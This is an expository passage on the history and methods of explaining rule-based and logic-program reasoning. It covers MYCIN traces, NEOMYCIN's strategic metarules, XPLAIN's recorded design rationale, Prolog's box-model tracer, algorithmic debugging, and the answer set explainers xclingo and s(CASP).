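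The published examples show another weakness of traces that identify rules only by number, which is that the same number can refer to different conditions. RULE037 requires an aerobic organism of uncertain identity in Shortliffe's chapter, but a facultative organism and an infection acquired outside the hospital in the hospital dialogue. The team had evidently revised or renumbered its rules between the two. An old record containing only "RULE037 succeeded" would lead a reader to the wrong conditions unless someone had kept the old rule.

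When the researchers reviewed MYCIN's poor answers in 1979 and 1980, they also found problems with how it handled conversation. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the program did not remember earlier exchanges, so every question had to be complete in itself. Some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and had already discussed with the program.

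### Traces in current rule engines

Many rule engines today can produce the kind of record that HOW relied on. Several use Datalog, a language of if-then rules for querying data. *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming* (2026) notes that two Datalog systems, Soufflé and Nemo, can return a proof tree for any fact they derive. Suppose a network has a link from point 1 to point 2 with a weight of 7, and a link from point 2 to point 9 with a weight of 3. The system derives that point 9 is reachable from point 1 at a total weight of 10, and the proof tree shows that this fact came from both links.

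Engines that run the same rules can differ in what they record. In *Does SRL Pave the Road to Explainable Reasoning?*, Maes, Tam and colleagues (2026) built two engines for a draft rule language from the web standards body W3C. One works forwards from the facts and outputs its conclusions with no record of where they came from. The other combines forward and backward chaining, and the backward part produces proof trees as a by-product. In their speed tests, both engines derived the same number of facts every time, and the one with proof trees was two to six times faster, mainly because it evaluates the rules directly instead of through a general query system. The tests therefore show that an engine with proof trees need not be slow, but not that recording proofs saves time.

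Proof records can also be incomplete. *No Snake Oil* (2026) describes a tool that checks Python packages and encodes the derivation of each fact in the fact's name. The name R1[R2[F1,F2],F3] means that rule R2 was applied to facts F1 and F2, and then rule R1 was applied to the result and fact F3. The names omit built-in tests, such as text matching. They also omit negated conditions, because these don't refer to any particular fact. Users who need the full derivation have to read the rule as well. A record like this would have left out the key step in Davis's debugging session, where RULE184 succeeded because the category was *not* known.

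*VADAOrchestra* (2026) describes a system in which a language model selects tools and rules, and a log records each step as it happens. Replaying the log on the same data reproduces the derived facts without the language model. This checks the derivations but not whether the model's choices were good, because the replay reuses them.

### Full traces and short explanations

How much of a trace to show is still an open question. In *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025) describe an explanation tool they built to help people check and improve rules. They added it to a platform for making phone apps and demonstrated it on loan applications. In their example, an applicant named Alex has a credit score of 680, an income of $5,000 a month and debt payments of $2,000 a month. One rule divides debt payments by income to get a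 ratio of 0.40, and another refuses the loan because the ratio is above 0.35.

A *trace-based* explanation gives the whole chain, including both rules and Alex's debt and income. A *contextual* explanation gives only the last rule and the facts it used. The difference is like that between following MYCIN's reasoning with repeated commands and printing a single rule with the original RULE command. Seneviratne and colleagues recommend the full trace for finding unexpected interactions between rules, and the contextual one for checking a single rule or talking to people without technical training.

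The shorter, contextual explanation can leave out information the reader needs. If someone had mistyped Alex's income, the full trace would show the wrong figure, but the contextual explanation would show only the ratio. The tool also has a plain-language version, in which Alex is ineligible because he is a person and has a ratio of 0.4. This is faithful to the rule, which first requires the applicant to be a person. But half of the explanation is a fact that is true of every applicant, and it omits the limit that Alex exceeded.

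The tool can also compare cases. A *contrastive* explanation lists the differences between Alex and Charlie, a successful applicant with the same income, debt payments of $1,000 and a credit score of 700. It includes their credit scores, although the rule that refused Alex didn't use his. A *counterfactual* explanation is supposed to show the smallest change that would get Alex the loan, but the method looks for the most similar approved applicant on file. Charlie is the only one in this example, so the explanation gives his ratio of 0.2 and his higher credit score. Alex could get under the limit by reducing his payments to just below $1,750, with no change to his credit score. To find the actual threshold, someone would have to vary the debt and rerun the rules, or read the limit in the rule that the full trace prints.

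Seneviratne and colleagues had not yet tested the four types with users, so their advice about which type suits which reader rests on the design and this one example.

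## NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN: supplying the reasons that rules leave out

MYCIN's rules came from medical experts, so they looked like good teaching material. Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach from them. GUIDON took a medical student through a case in conversation, generated its teaching material from the rules, and kept a model of what the student knew (Clancey, 1979). Clancey had thought of the job as a routine application of MYCIN's explanation facility. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) calls it "completely surprising" how little that facility could do for a student.

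When MYCIN answered WHY with a rule, a doctor could often supply the medical reasons behind it, but a student couldn't. Students also had to learn how to approach new patients, which a list of the rules MYCIN had used on one patient didn't teach them. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds. *Support* is the rationale for a rule (unrelated to the support records of truth maintenance). *Structure* is the set of categories and relations that organize the subject, such as which diseases are kinds of which. *Strategy* is the plan for ordering goals and questions.

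### Support: the tetracycline rule

Under one of MYCIN's rules, a patient younger than 8 should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. Clancey wrote an essay about this rule in his first months on the project. In Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. The missing reasoning is a causal chain:

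```
a young child takes tetracycline
→ the drug settles in the growing bones
→ the teeth become discolored
→ this is an undesirable change to the body
→ do not prescribe tetracycline
```

MYCIN can prescribe correctly without the middle steps because they are the same for every child. They matter in unusual cases. If the infection might kill the child, a doctor who knows that the drug only harms the teeth can decide to use it anyway. MYCIN's rule does not indicate whether it guards against damaged teeth or a fatal reaction.

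When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. This suggests that the experts didn't simply have the chain above in mind and leave it out to save space. Someone therefore has to construct the support for a rule and decide where to stop. The chain doesn't explain how the drug gets into the bones, and a full answer would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something they already understand, such as why people don't want black teeth.

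He describes a program that applied this idea to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Bacterial infections tend to follow one script, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program restates the evidence in each rule as one or more steps of this script. For a rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, it prints that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that the blood can carry it from the lungs to the brain.

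Clancey advises against putting these steps into the diagnostic rules because doctors can't confirm many of the steps directly. They usually work out how an organism got into the body after they have identified it, so a program that tried to establish the route first would ask questions nobody could answer.

### Structure: the white blood cell rule

Another rule applies if a complete blood count is available and the white cell count is below 2.5. It gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas* (0.5) and *Klebsiella* (0.5). The two conditions look alike, but only the low count is evidence. The other condition stops MYCIN from asking for the white cell count when no complete blood count has been done. MYCIN's rule language can't express that the white cell count is part of the complete blood count. The knowledge base also doesn't contain the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

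To explain the rule, Clancey goes up from the low count to a general idea about infection, then back down to particular bacteria:

```
white cell count below 2.5
→ leukopenia (too few white cells)
→ weakened immune system
→ patient with lowered defenses
→ infection by organisms normally found in the body
→ gram-negative rods and enterobacteriaceae
→ E. coli, Pseudomonas and Klebsiella
```

The rule goes directly from the first line to the last, and MYCIN has no entry for leukopenia. With the middle lines in place, a tutor could point out that a separate rule about patients taking steroids works the same way, because steroids also weaken the immune system, and a student could learn that one idea instead of two lists of bacteria.

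### Strategy: the alcoholism rule

RULE535, the one that links alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence about the organism.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of the rule's conditions serves as a plan for the interview, although it makes no logical difference when conditions are joined by "and". MYCIN tests the conditions from the top, so it establishes that the patient has meningitis before it determines the type, and determines the type before it considers particular bacteria. The fourth condition keeps it from asking whether a small child drinks alcohol. A user who types WHY sees the conditions in this order but gets no explanation for the order.

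MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, which reflected no plan. In one consultation that Clancey prints, it asks in quick succession about crowded living conditions, alcohol, ear infections, removal of the spleen and burns. A student could not learn how doctors think by studying this sequence.

### NEOMYCIN: a strategy written down

Davis had already given MYCIN some *metarules*, which are rules about how to use other rules. One suggests that, for a pelvic abscess, MYCIN should try rules that mention enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. The principle behind this is to consider common causes first, but the metarule doesn't contain it, and every other disease would need its own metarule.

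Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* (1981) presented a version of MYCIN reorganized to separate strategy from medical knowledge. The program's metarules state general principles, and a separate classification of diseases supplies the particulars. For example, one metarule is to pursue the common causes of a hypothesis, and a later one is to pursue any unusual causes. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up its unusual causes and finds gram-negative rods, enterobacteriaceae and listeria.

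The metarules are grouped under *tasks*, which are goals such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding. In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) count 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mention medicine. A metarule's condition refers to what the program knows about the patient and the diseases. Its action starts another task, applies a medical rule or finds out a fact.

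NEOMYCIN keeps a trace of every task it starts and every metarule that succeeds, along with the hypothesis or finding involved and any questions it asked. To answer WHY, it looks up the metarule that led to the current step, then gives the metarule's task and the condition that made it apply.

In their example, the patient is Mary, aged 42, who has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks how long the headache has lasted, then how severe it is. At this point the user types WHY three times:

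| | What NEOMYCIN is trying to do | Why this step applies |
|---|---|---|
| First WHY | Characterize the latest information and develop the list of possible diagnoses | Severity is a characterizing feature of headache |
| Second WHY | Consider recent findings thoroughly | The headache is a new finding, so the program must characterize it before using it |
| Third WHY | Gather identifying information | The user must state the problem |

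These answers explain why NEOMYCIN asks the question at this point. The user has just reported a headache, and NEOMYCIN finishes describing a finding before it draws conclusions from it. TEIRESIAS could not explain why a question came when it did, as Davis had conceded.

The same task can produce different explanations. NEOMYCIN later asks whether Mary has a fever, because it is testing for infection and fever is strongly associated with infection. Later still, it asks about the results of past biopsies, because one kind of result would make tuberculosis more likely. Both questions come from the task of testing a hypothesis, but through different metarules. The user can also ask for an abstract explanation, which leaves out details such as the headache and gives only the principle, so a student could apply it to another patient.

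NEOMYCIN's explanations are highly faithful to its reasoning because the metarules that supply them also run the consultation. Hasling and colleagues found that this held only where all the control was in the metarules. Some choices were still coded in Lisp functions, and the program couldn't explain them adequately, so the team rewrote two of the functions as tasks. The trace also leaves out metarules that failed.

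Unravelling MYCIN's rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them. Clancey warns that this approach turns the expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", who may need a lot of help. In his 1993 notes, he describes a less obvious problem with replacing the advice "ask a general question first" with the circumstances that justify it, such as being in a hurry when the finding is rare. The program then needs information on how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it may fail to use the advice in other cases where it would have helped.

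The reasons also have limited depth. NEOMYCIN could not explain why its metarules were in a particular order or what justified them. A student who reads that "fever is strongly associated with infection" does not learn why infections cause fever.

### XPLAIN: keeping the programmer's reasons

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) traced the missing reasons to the programmer, who has to think about why each step of an advisory program is sensible but puts only the steps in the code. He compared this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His solution was to have another program write the advisory program and record the reasons for its steps.

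The subject was digitalis, a heart drug that comes from the foxglove and is poisonous in large doses. One danger is that it raises the heart's *automaticity*, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood also raises automaticity, so a patient with either needs less digitalis.

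MIT already had a Digitalis Advisor that made these adjustments and explained itself by translating its code into English. When a patient's calcium was high, it reported setting "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75. It couldn't mention automaticity because that was nowhere in the code. In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction in the dose, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery.

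XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contains facts, such as the causal links between potassium, automaticity and fibrillation. The *domain principles* are general methods for achieving goals. A component called the Writer breaks the goal of administering digitalis into more and more specific goals, until it reaches operations that a computer can carry out. It keeps the resulting tree, which Swartout calls the *refinement structure*.

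One branch of the tree deals with anticipating an overdose:

1. The Writer has the goal of anticipating digitalis toxicity. It finds a principle for anticipating the toxicity of any drug.
2. The principle contains a pattern to look for in the domain model, namely a finding that can cause the same dangerous condition as too much of the drug.
3. The Writer searches the model and finds two matches, low potassium and high calcium.
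4. The principle also contains a method with blanks in it: if the finding is present, reduce the dose of the drug, and otherwise maintain it. The Writer fills in the blanks once for each match.
5. It adds the new steps to the tree under the original goal, and saves the matches.

Suppose the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the user types "why?". XPLAIN finds the current step on the stack, then looks in the refinement structure to see how that step came to be written. Its answer has three parts:

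| Part of the answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity | The goal above the current step |
| Low potassium raises automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and so does extra digitalis | The match that the Writer found in the domain model |
| So if potassium is low, the system reduces the dose | The current step |

The old advisor had the information for the first and third parts but not the second. When the program then asks about calcium, XPLAIN uses its record of what it has already explained to give a shorter answer, and points out that calcium works in the same way as potassium.

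The second part gives the medical rationale and also accurately explains why the program contains this step. Without those causal links, the Writer would have found no match and written no check for potassium. A programmer could confirm this by deleting a link and running the Writer again, which would be a counterfactual test of the program's design rather than of a single run.

If a patient has both low potassium and high calcium, the program reduces the dose twice. Before writing this code, the Writer checks in the model that neither condition causes the other and that their effects are additive. It also chooses a method that multiplies the dose by a fraction, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative. In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

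Checking that the effects add up exposed an error in the old advisor. It had reduced the dose for patients with myxedema, a thyroid disease, as if the disease made them more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema failed the test, so Swartout went back to the medical literature. He found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belongs in a different part of the calculation. The old program had accurately reported its myxedema step, but the step was unsound, and a more detailed trace would not have revealed the problem. This is only one case, but it is good evidence that writing down reasons can improve a program as well as its explanations.

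XPLAIN's explanations went no deeper than its domain model and principles. It could report that low potassium raises automaticity, but not why. When the program needed numerical weights, XPLAIN asked the developer for them, so a user who asked why a factor was 0.8 instead of 0.7 would probably have gotten no answer. XPLAIN also couldn't explain the Writer's checks, although Swartout admits that whether two effects are additive is a medical question. Users therefore couldn't see the test that had caught the myxedema error.

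Someone has to write the model and the principles in a form the Writer can use. Swartout at first feared that automatic programming would be too hard, but he came to think the main difficulty was representing the knowledge, which any explanation based on understanding the program would require anyway. He rebuilt only parts of the Digitalis Advisor and had not yet rebuilt the routines for judging whether the drug was helping the patient.

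Swartout continued this approach with Johanna Moore in the Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, describes their idea of storing the plan behind each explanation. If the user didn't understand, the program could look up what it had been trying to explain and how, then plan a different version.

### Fitting the reasons to the reader

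A chain of causes that suits a specialist may be too long for a student. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that reasons with causal rules and chooses which links to mention. Each concept has a complexity score and an importance score, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. By default, the program mentions concepts whose complexity is between the user's level and two points above it. It also includes any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's level.

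In one example, the program explains how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. It tells a user at level 3 that the glands cause high blood calcium, which causes the stones. A user at level 6 gets a longer chain. The glands stimulate the cells that break down bone, the bone releases calcium into the blood, and more calcium then reaches the urine. High blood calcium has a complexity of 3, so the program would normally omit it at level 6, but includes it because its importance is 8. Users can ask for more detail.

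The program can also explain why a clue is inconclusive. For example, some compounds in the fluid around a fetus suggest that its red blood cells are breaking down. The program explains how the breakdown produces these compounds, then adds that the mother's blood could also have produced them if it got into the fluid.

The program selects these explanations from the chain it reasons with, so a short explanation can omit a cause but can't introduce one that played no part. The system's builders have to enter the scores by hand, and a single number is a crude measure of what someone knows. At some point they also stop dividing a mechanism into smaller steps and attach a sentence or two of prepared text, which the program can print but can't answer questions about.

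### A second program that explains the first

The systems described so far draw their explanations from structures used to run or write the program. *Reconstructive Explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1989) treats explanation as a separate problem, to be solved by a second program. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992) argues that existing explanation facilities serve the engineers who maintain a system better than they serve its users, because they offer little more than a trace of detailed steps. In the alternative it proposes, the second program uses its own knowledge to build an account for the user that need not follow the steps the first program took. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) applies this approach to plans for machining metal parts. The tool it describes ignores the trace and reconstructs "possible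 lines of reasoning" that could have led to the plan.

An invented case shows what this can gain and lose. Suppose a patient with meningitis has a low white cell count and is also taking steroids. MYCIN's rule about white cells gives *E. coli* a certainty of 0.75, and its rule about steroids, which has a factor of 0.4, raises the total to 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.85. A trace would list both rules and all their conditions, including whether a blood count is available. A second program might start from *E. coli* and explain that steroids have weakened the patient's defenses, so bacteria that normally live in the body have caused an infection.

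The second account is medically sound and much easier to follow, but it leaves out the stronger piece of evidence. If the laboratory reported that it had mixed up the blood samples, a doctor who had read only this account would see no reason to reconsider, even though the certainty of *E. coli* should fall from 0.85 to 0.4.

### Does an explanation have to follow the steps?

There are good arguments for giving up the trace as an explanation. Gilbert objects that it follows the organization of the knowledge base, repeats any deduction the program made twice, and gives minute detail to users who want an overview. Even Davis, who put accuracy first in TEIRESIAS, had suggested separating the explanation of a result from the way the program found it. Clancey's physicians could not have retraced their steps for many of the rules they followed.

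An explanation can be useful when it is false. Clancey reports that medical students learned to think of bacteria "eating" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has since discredited the idea, but it still works as a memory aid. Swartout wanted XPLAIN to tell similar "white lies". The first Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed fraction once potassium fell below a threshold, and a later version reduced it more the lower the potassium was. A teacher might describe the threshold first because it is simpler. Swartout proposed that XPLAIN would first explain an earlier version of the program, then use a record of what had changed to explain the correct one.

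A second program with its own knowledge has no such link unless its designers build one. Swartout objected to prepared text because programmers can change the code without changing the text. A similar problem could arise here if someone corrected a rule in the first program and the second kept giving the old reason. The designers would also have to build and maintain two bodies of knowledge. Swartout considered a related method, in which a program would work backwards from finished code to the principles behind it. He concluded that it would need as much knowledge as XPLAIN and would often find more than one possible answer.

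The simplest method, explaining from a trace, was the most widely used. Tong noted in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial tools for building such systems used it, while some experts argued for completely separating the knowledge used to explain from the knowledge used to solve the problem.

Some of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. Southwick distinguishes explanation as a form of problem solving from the explanation of a reasoning process, and the two suit different requests. A student who asks why steroids make *E. coli* more likely wants the medical reason, so a reconstructed answer will do if it is medically correct. A doctor deciding whether to accept the program's advice about a particular patient needs to know which evidence the program used, and a reconstructed answer could mislead them about that.

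In his 1993 notes, Clancey keeps the division into strategy, structure and support, but withdraws the idea that support is an objective record of why a rule is true. He writes that people can find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change, so it is more useful to record what was wrong with the previous version. The expert who added RULE383 to MYCIN left this kind of note, describing the mistake that the new rule was meant to prevent.

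He also says that if he could start again in 1975, he would give medical students MYCIN itself before building GUIDON, challenge them to find patients in the clinic that it got wrong, and have them explain why it failed.

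## Prolog debuggers and answer set programs: tracing a proof and rebuilding one

A logic program is a set of facts and rules. The programmer states what holds, and an interpreter or solver searches for proofs of what follows.

Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, uses backward chaining, so a trace of its steps also records its attempts at a proof. Solvers for *answer set programs*, a later kind of logic program, search in a way that few readers could follow, so the tools that explain their results build a proof after the search ends. This again raises the question of whether an explanation has to follow a program's steps.

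### Four ports on a box

Prolog tries its rules in the order the programmer wrote them, and the conditions of each rule from left to right. When a condition fails, Prolog backtracks automatically, as PLANNER did. The SICStus Prolog manual page *The Procedure Box Control Flow Model* lists this sudden backtracking among the main things that confuse novices.

In 1980 Lawrence Byrd introduced a way to picture it. According to *Observational semantics of the Prolog Resolution Box Model* (2007), he wanted to help users of what was then a new language, and almost all Prolog tracers still use his terms. Byrd drew each call as a box with four openings, or *ports*:

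- *Call*: Prolog enters the box to prove a goal.
- *Exit*: Prolog has found a proof and leaves.
- *Redo*: a later goal has failed, so Prolog comes back in to look for another proof.
- *Fail*: there are no more proofs to find.

Suppose a gardener wants a place for a seedling that is both warm and free. This program has four *clauses*, one rule and three facts. The sign `:-` means "if", and P is a variable:

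```
place(P) :- warm(P), free(P).
warm(shelf).
warm(bench).
free(bench).
```

If the gardener asks for a place, the tracer prints:

```
 1  Call: place(P)
 2     Call: warm(P)
 3     Exit: warm(shelf)
 4     Call: free(shelf)
 5     Fail: free(shelf)
 6     Redo: warm(P)
 7     Exit: warm(bench)
 8     Call: free(bench)
 9     Exit: free(bench)
10  Exit: place(bench)
```

The shelf is warm, but no fact lists it as free. Prolog re-enters the box for `warm`, which returns the bench, and the bench is free. A failed attempt in PLANNER left no record, but lines 3 to 6 record this one, so the gardener can see that Prolog tried the shelf and which condition failed.

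Each additional place Prolog tries and rejects adds four lines to the trace. If the gardener has two seedlings and wants two warm places far enough apart, Prolog may have to try every pair. The trace can then reach 440 lines with 10 warm places and 40,400 with 100. *Visualizing miniKanren Search with a Fine-Grained Small-Step Semantics* (2025) argues that such traces are very long and leave the user to rebuild the logical structure from small steps. AND/OR trees, like the one MYCIN searched, show that structure directly but become cluttered in complex programs.

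*Une sémantique observationnelle du modèle des boîtes pour la résolution de programmes* (2007) reports that Byrd criticized tracers for shortening the trace by jumping straight to the next untried option. He thought users would get lost unless the trace undid each step in turn. The debugger in *Reversible Debugging in Logic Programming* (2020) can also run the trace itself backwards, which helps programmers who have stepped past the failure they wanted to examine.

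### Finding the false clause by asking questions

A programmer with a box trace still has to find the line where the program went wrong. Ehud Shapiro (not the Shapiro who wrote Sniffer) automated most of that search in a thesis published in 1983. In his method, *algorithmic debugging*, the debugger keeps the tree of calls with their results and asks the programmer whether particular results are right. If a result is right, the debugger drops that call and everything below it, and if it is wrong, the debugger searches only that call and the calls below it. The search ends at a call with a wrong result whose subcalls all gave right ones. The clause used there is faulty because it derived a false conclusion from true conditions.

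Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, give a small example in another language, Haskell. A program should sort the list [1,3] but returns [3,1]. It works by sorting everything after the first number and then inserting the first number in its place. The tree has six calls, shown here with the size of each branch:

```
sort [1,3] gives [3,1]                 6   known to be wrong
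├── sort [3] gives [3]                 3
│   ├── sort [] gives []               1
│   └── insert 3 into [] gives [3]     1
└── insert 1 into [3] gives [3,1]      2
    └── insert 1 into [] gives [1]     1
```

Shapiro's *divide-and-query* strategy asks about the largest branch that contains no more than half of the remaining calls:

1. Does sorting [3] give [3]? Yes, so three calls drop out and three remain.
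2. Does inserting 1 into [] give [1]? Yes, so two remain.
3. Does inserting 1 into [3] give [3,1]? No, and its only subcall was right.

The programmer has therefore traced the fault, without reading any code, to the clause for inserting a number into a non-empty list. The clause tests whether the new number is greater than or equal to the first number in the list, but it should test whether the new number is less than or equal to it.

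If every question halves the tree, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of its size, so 1,000 calls need about 10 questions and a million need about 20. Not every tree can be halved this way, and a call with a thousand direct subcalls may take a thousand questions. Insa and Silva measured the number of questions on 28 programs by treating each call in turn as the faulty one. For a program with 4,619 calls, Shapiro's strategy needed about 13 questions on average, while searching from the bottom up needed about 2,300. For another program, with 1,357 calls, Shapiro's strategy needed about 74, presumably because of the shape of the tree. Insa and Silva also showed that the strategy asks some unnecessary questions because it counts a call that the programmer has already marked as wrong. Their corrected version reduced the average share of calls it asked about from 14.6% to 13.3%.

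The work of answering a debugger's questions depends on their length as well as their number. A debugger for the language Mercury once produced a question more than 1,400 lines long while it was being used to debug a compiler. A later version let users mark the wrong part of a result, then jumped to the code that had computed that part.

The method also needs someone who knows the intended answers. *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis* (2023) calls this source of answers an *oracle* and notes that it is usually the user. But programmers don't always have an intended answer. If the faulty program sorts [2,1,3], the debugger may ask whether inserting 2 into [3,1] should give [3,2,1]. The programmer wrote the insertion code for lists that are already in order, so neither yes nor no is clearly correct. Some debuggers accept "I don't know" and ask about a different call.

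Missing answers need a different search. Suppose the shelf is free and the gardener wonders why Prolog never offers it. Every clause in the program is true, so the debugger has to look instead for a true statement that no clause can derive from true conditions, which here is `free(shelf)`. Line 5 of the trace contains the clue, but it looks just like a failure the gardener would have wanted. *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* (2019) adds that diagnosing a missing answer takes all the answers to each call, and a box trace scatters these over separate Exit lines.

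*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) uses a language model as the oracle. The programs under test solve visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few example grids. The tree of calls is still an exact record of what the program derived, but the diagnosis depends on whether the model answers correctly. A mistaken "yes" makes the debugger drop the branch that contains the fault.

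### Programs with more than one answer

The order of the rules matters in Prolog, but not in answer set programming. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur survey ways of explaining answer set programs, Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, and use a fairy-tale example. The manager of the Bremen Town Musicians has a 25-year-old donkey and three rules:

- The manager sells a donkey if it is old and not a musician.
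- A donkey is a musician if the manager doesn't sell it.
- A donkey is old if its age is over 10.

Here "not" means that the rules give no reason to believe something. Prolog would loop, because selling the donkey depends on it not being a musician, which depends on not selling it. An answer set solver instead looks for *answer sets*. To test a candidate set, it assumes that everything outside the set is false and checks that the rules then derive exactly the statements in the set. This program has two answer sets. The manager sells the donkey in one, and the donkey becomes a musician in the other.

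To find them, a solver such as clingo first replaces the variables with every possible value. It then guesses that some statements are true or false, and turns each combination that leads to a conflict into a new constraint, much like de Kleer's nogoods. A log of this process would contain guesses, conflicts and new constraints. These are useful to someone improving the solver, but they don't explain why the manager should sell a donkey.

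### xclingo: labels and hidden steps

xclingo is a tool that explains clingo's answers with trees of reasons. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, describe how the program's author controls these trees with labels. One kind of label attaches an English sentence to a rule, and another attaches it to a statement, whichever rule produced it. A third instruction selects the conclusions to explain. All three are comments in the code, so an ordinary solver ignores them.

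*Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023) precisely defines the explanations used in xclingo's second version. A *support graph* assigns each statement in the answer set one rule that concludes it and whose conditions hold in that set. It links the statement to the rule's positive conditions, those without a "not". The same instance of a rule can't be assigned to two statements. The graph counts as an explanation only if its links contain no cycles. A second answer set program computes these graphs, and Cabalar and Muñiz prove that it finds all the explanations and only those. The links resemble the support records of truth maintenance, but xclingo's second version derives them from the finished answer set.

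For the donkey, xclingo's tree is short:

```
the manager sells the donkey
├── it is a donkey
└── it is old
    ├── it is a donkey
    └── its age is 25
```

Every line is correct, but the tree gives no hint that the manager could equally well have kept the donkey as a musician.

The tool's main example is a circuit in which closing one switch activates a relay, which closes a second switch and lights a bulb. An agent closes the first switch, but the bulb stays dark. The solver finds three answer sets: something broke the bulb, a power surge damaged the relay, or both. For the first answer set, the tree runs from the dark bulb to the damage to the event that caused it. The programmer began this event's label with "Hypothesis" because the event is an assumption the solver made to explain the dark bulb.

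xclingo skips any step without a label and attaches the steps below it to the next label up. In the circuit, a general rule carries each condition forward from one moment to the next unless something changes it. The author left this rule unlabeled, so the explanation of a bulb that is still dark at moment 20 is as short as the one for moment 1. An automatic mode labels everything, which suits debugging better. Cabalar and colleagues admit that choosing the right amount of detail can become a substantial job in its own right. The sentences also have the weakness of prepared text that Swartout pointed out, since someone can change a rule and forget its label.

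The tree for the power surge case has a more serious omission. It explains the dark bulb by stating that the second switch was open at the start, but it leaves out the surge, whose only effect on the bulb was to stop the relay from closing that switch. The rule that kept the switch open has the condition that *nothing changed it*, and xclingo never follows conditions of this kind. The surge does appear in the tree for the relay, so a user has to ask about both the bulb and the relay.

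Cabalar and Muñiz defend leaving out such conditions with another example of a light. Flipping the switch turns it on unless the fuse is blown, the bulb is broken, or there is a blackout and no generator. xclingo explains that the light is on because someone flipped the switch. A full explanation would also have to rule out every possible fault, including all the ways of breaking a bulb, even though none of them happened.

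### s(CASP): reasons for what is absent

Doctors and lawyers often need those missing reasons. s(CASP), another system for answer set programs, provides them by searching backwards from a question, as Prolog does. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, explain that its compiler generates a *dual* for each rule, a second rule that defines when the first fails. With these duals, s(CASP) can prove that a statement is absent in the same way it proves that one is present. If a statement could follow from either of two rules, explaining its absence means showing why both failed.

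For the donkey, s(CASP) gives the same reasons as xclingo and adds that there is no evidence that the donkey is a musician, because the system assumes that the manager sells it. The explanation for the sale therefore partly assumes the sale. This differs from the circular support that Doyle's system rejected, because the circle passes through two "not" conditions, which is how these rules express a free choice. A reader who notices the word "assumed" can tell that another answer may exist.

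In a larger example, the program recommends an implanted lens for Peter, a short-sighted student. The tree also shows why the program rejected the other treatments. It excluded laser surgery because he is short of money, glasses because he plays sports and wants something practical, and contact lenses because he is afraid to touch his eyes. His need for a corrective lens would also have excluded surgery, but s(CASP) stops at one sufficient reason. To learn what would change the recommendation, a doctor has to change a fact and run the program again. If Peter had rich parents, the rules would allow either surgery or the implant.

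Authors can also hide steps in s(CASP), which has three levels of detail, from selected statements only to the complete tree with the compiler's own rules. A separate option adds the absent statements. Predefined patterns turn the tree into stilted English, but authors can replace these patterns with their own sentences.

### One answer with a million explanations

Even a program with a single answer set can have a huge number of valid trees. Cabalar and Muñiz describe squads of soldiers on a row of hills, where each squad has a captain and two riflemen. When a captain signals, both riflemen fire, and the next captain signals on hearing a shot. An explanation of the last signal needs only one shot from each hill, so with two options per hill there are 2^*n* explanations for *n* hills, or more than a million for twenty hills.

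The first version of xclingo expanded every tree, and its running time grew exponentially. The second version finds one, several or all of the trees on request. A single tree is much easier to read, but it shows only one rifleman on each hill, which makes him seem necessary even though the signal would have gone on without him.

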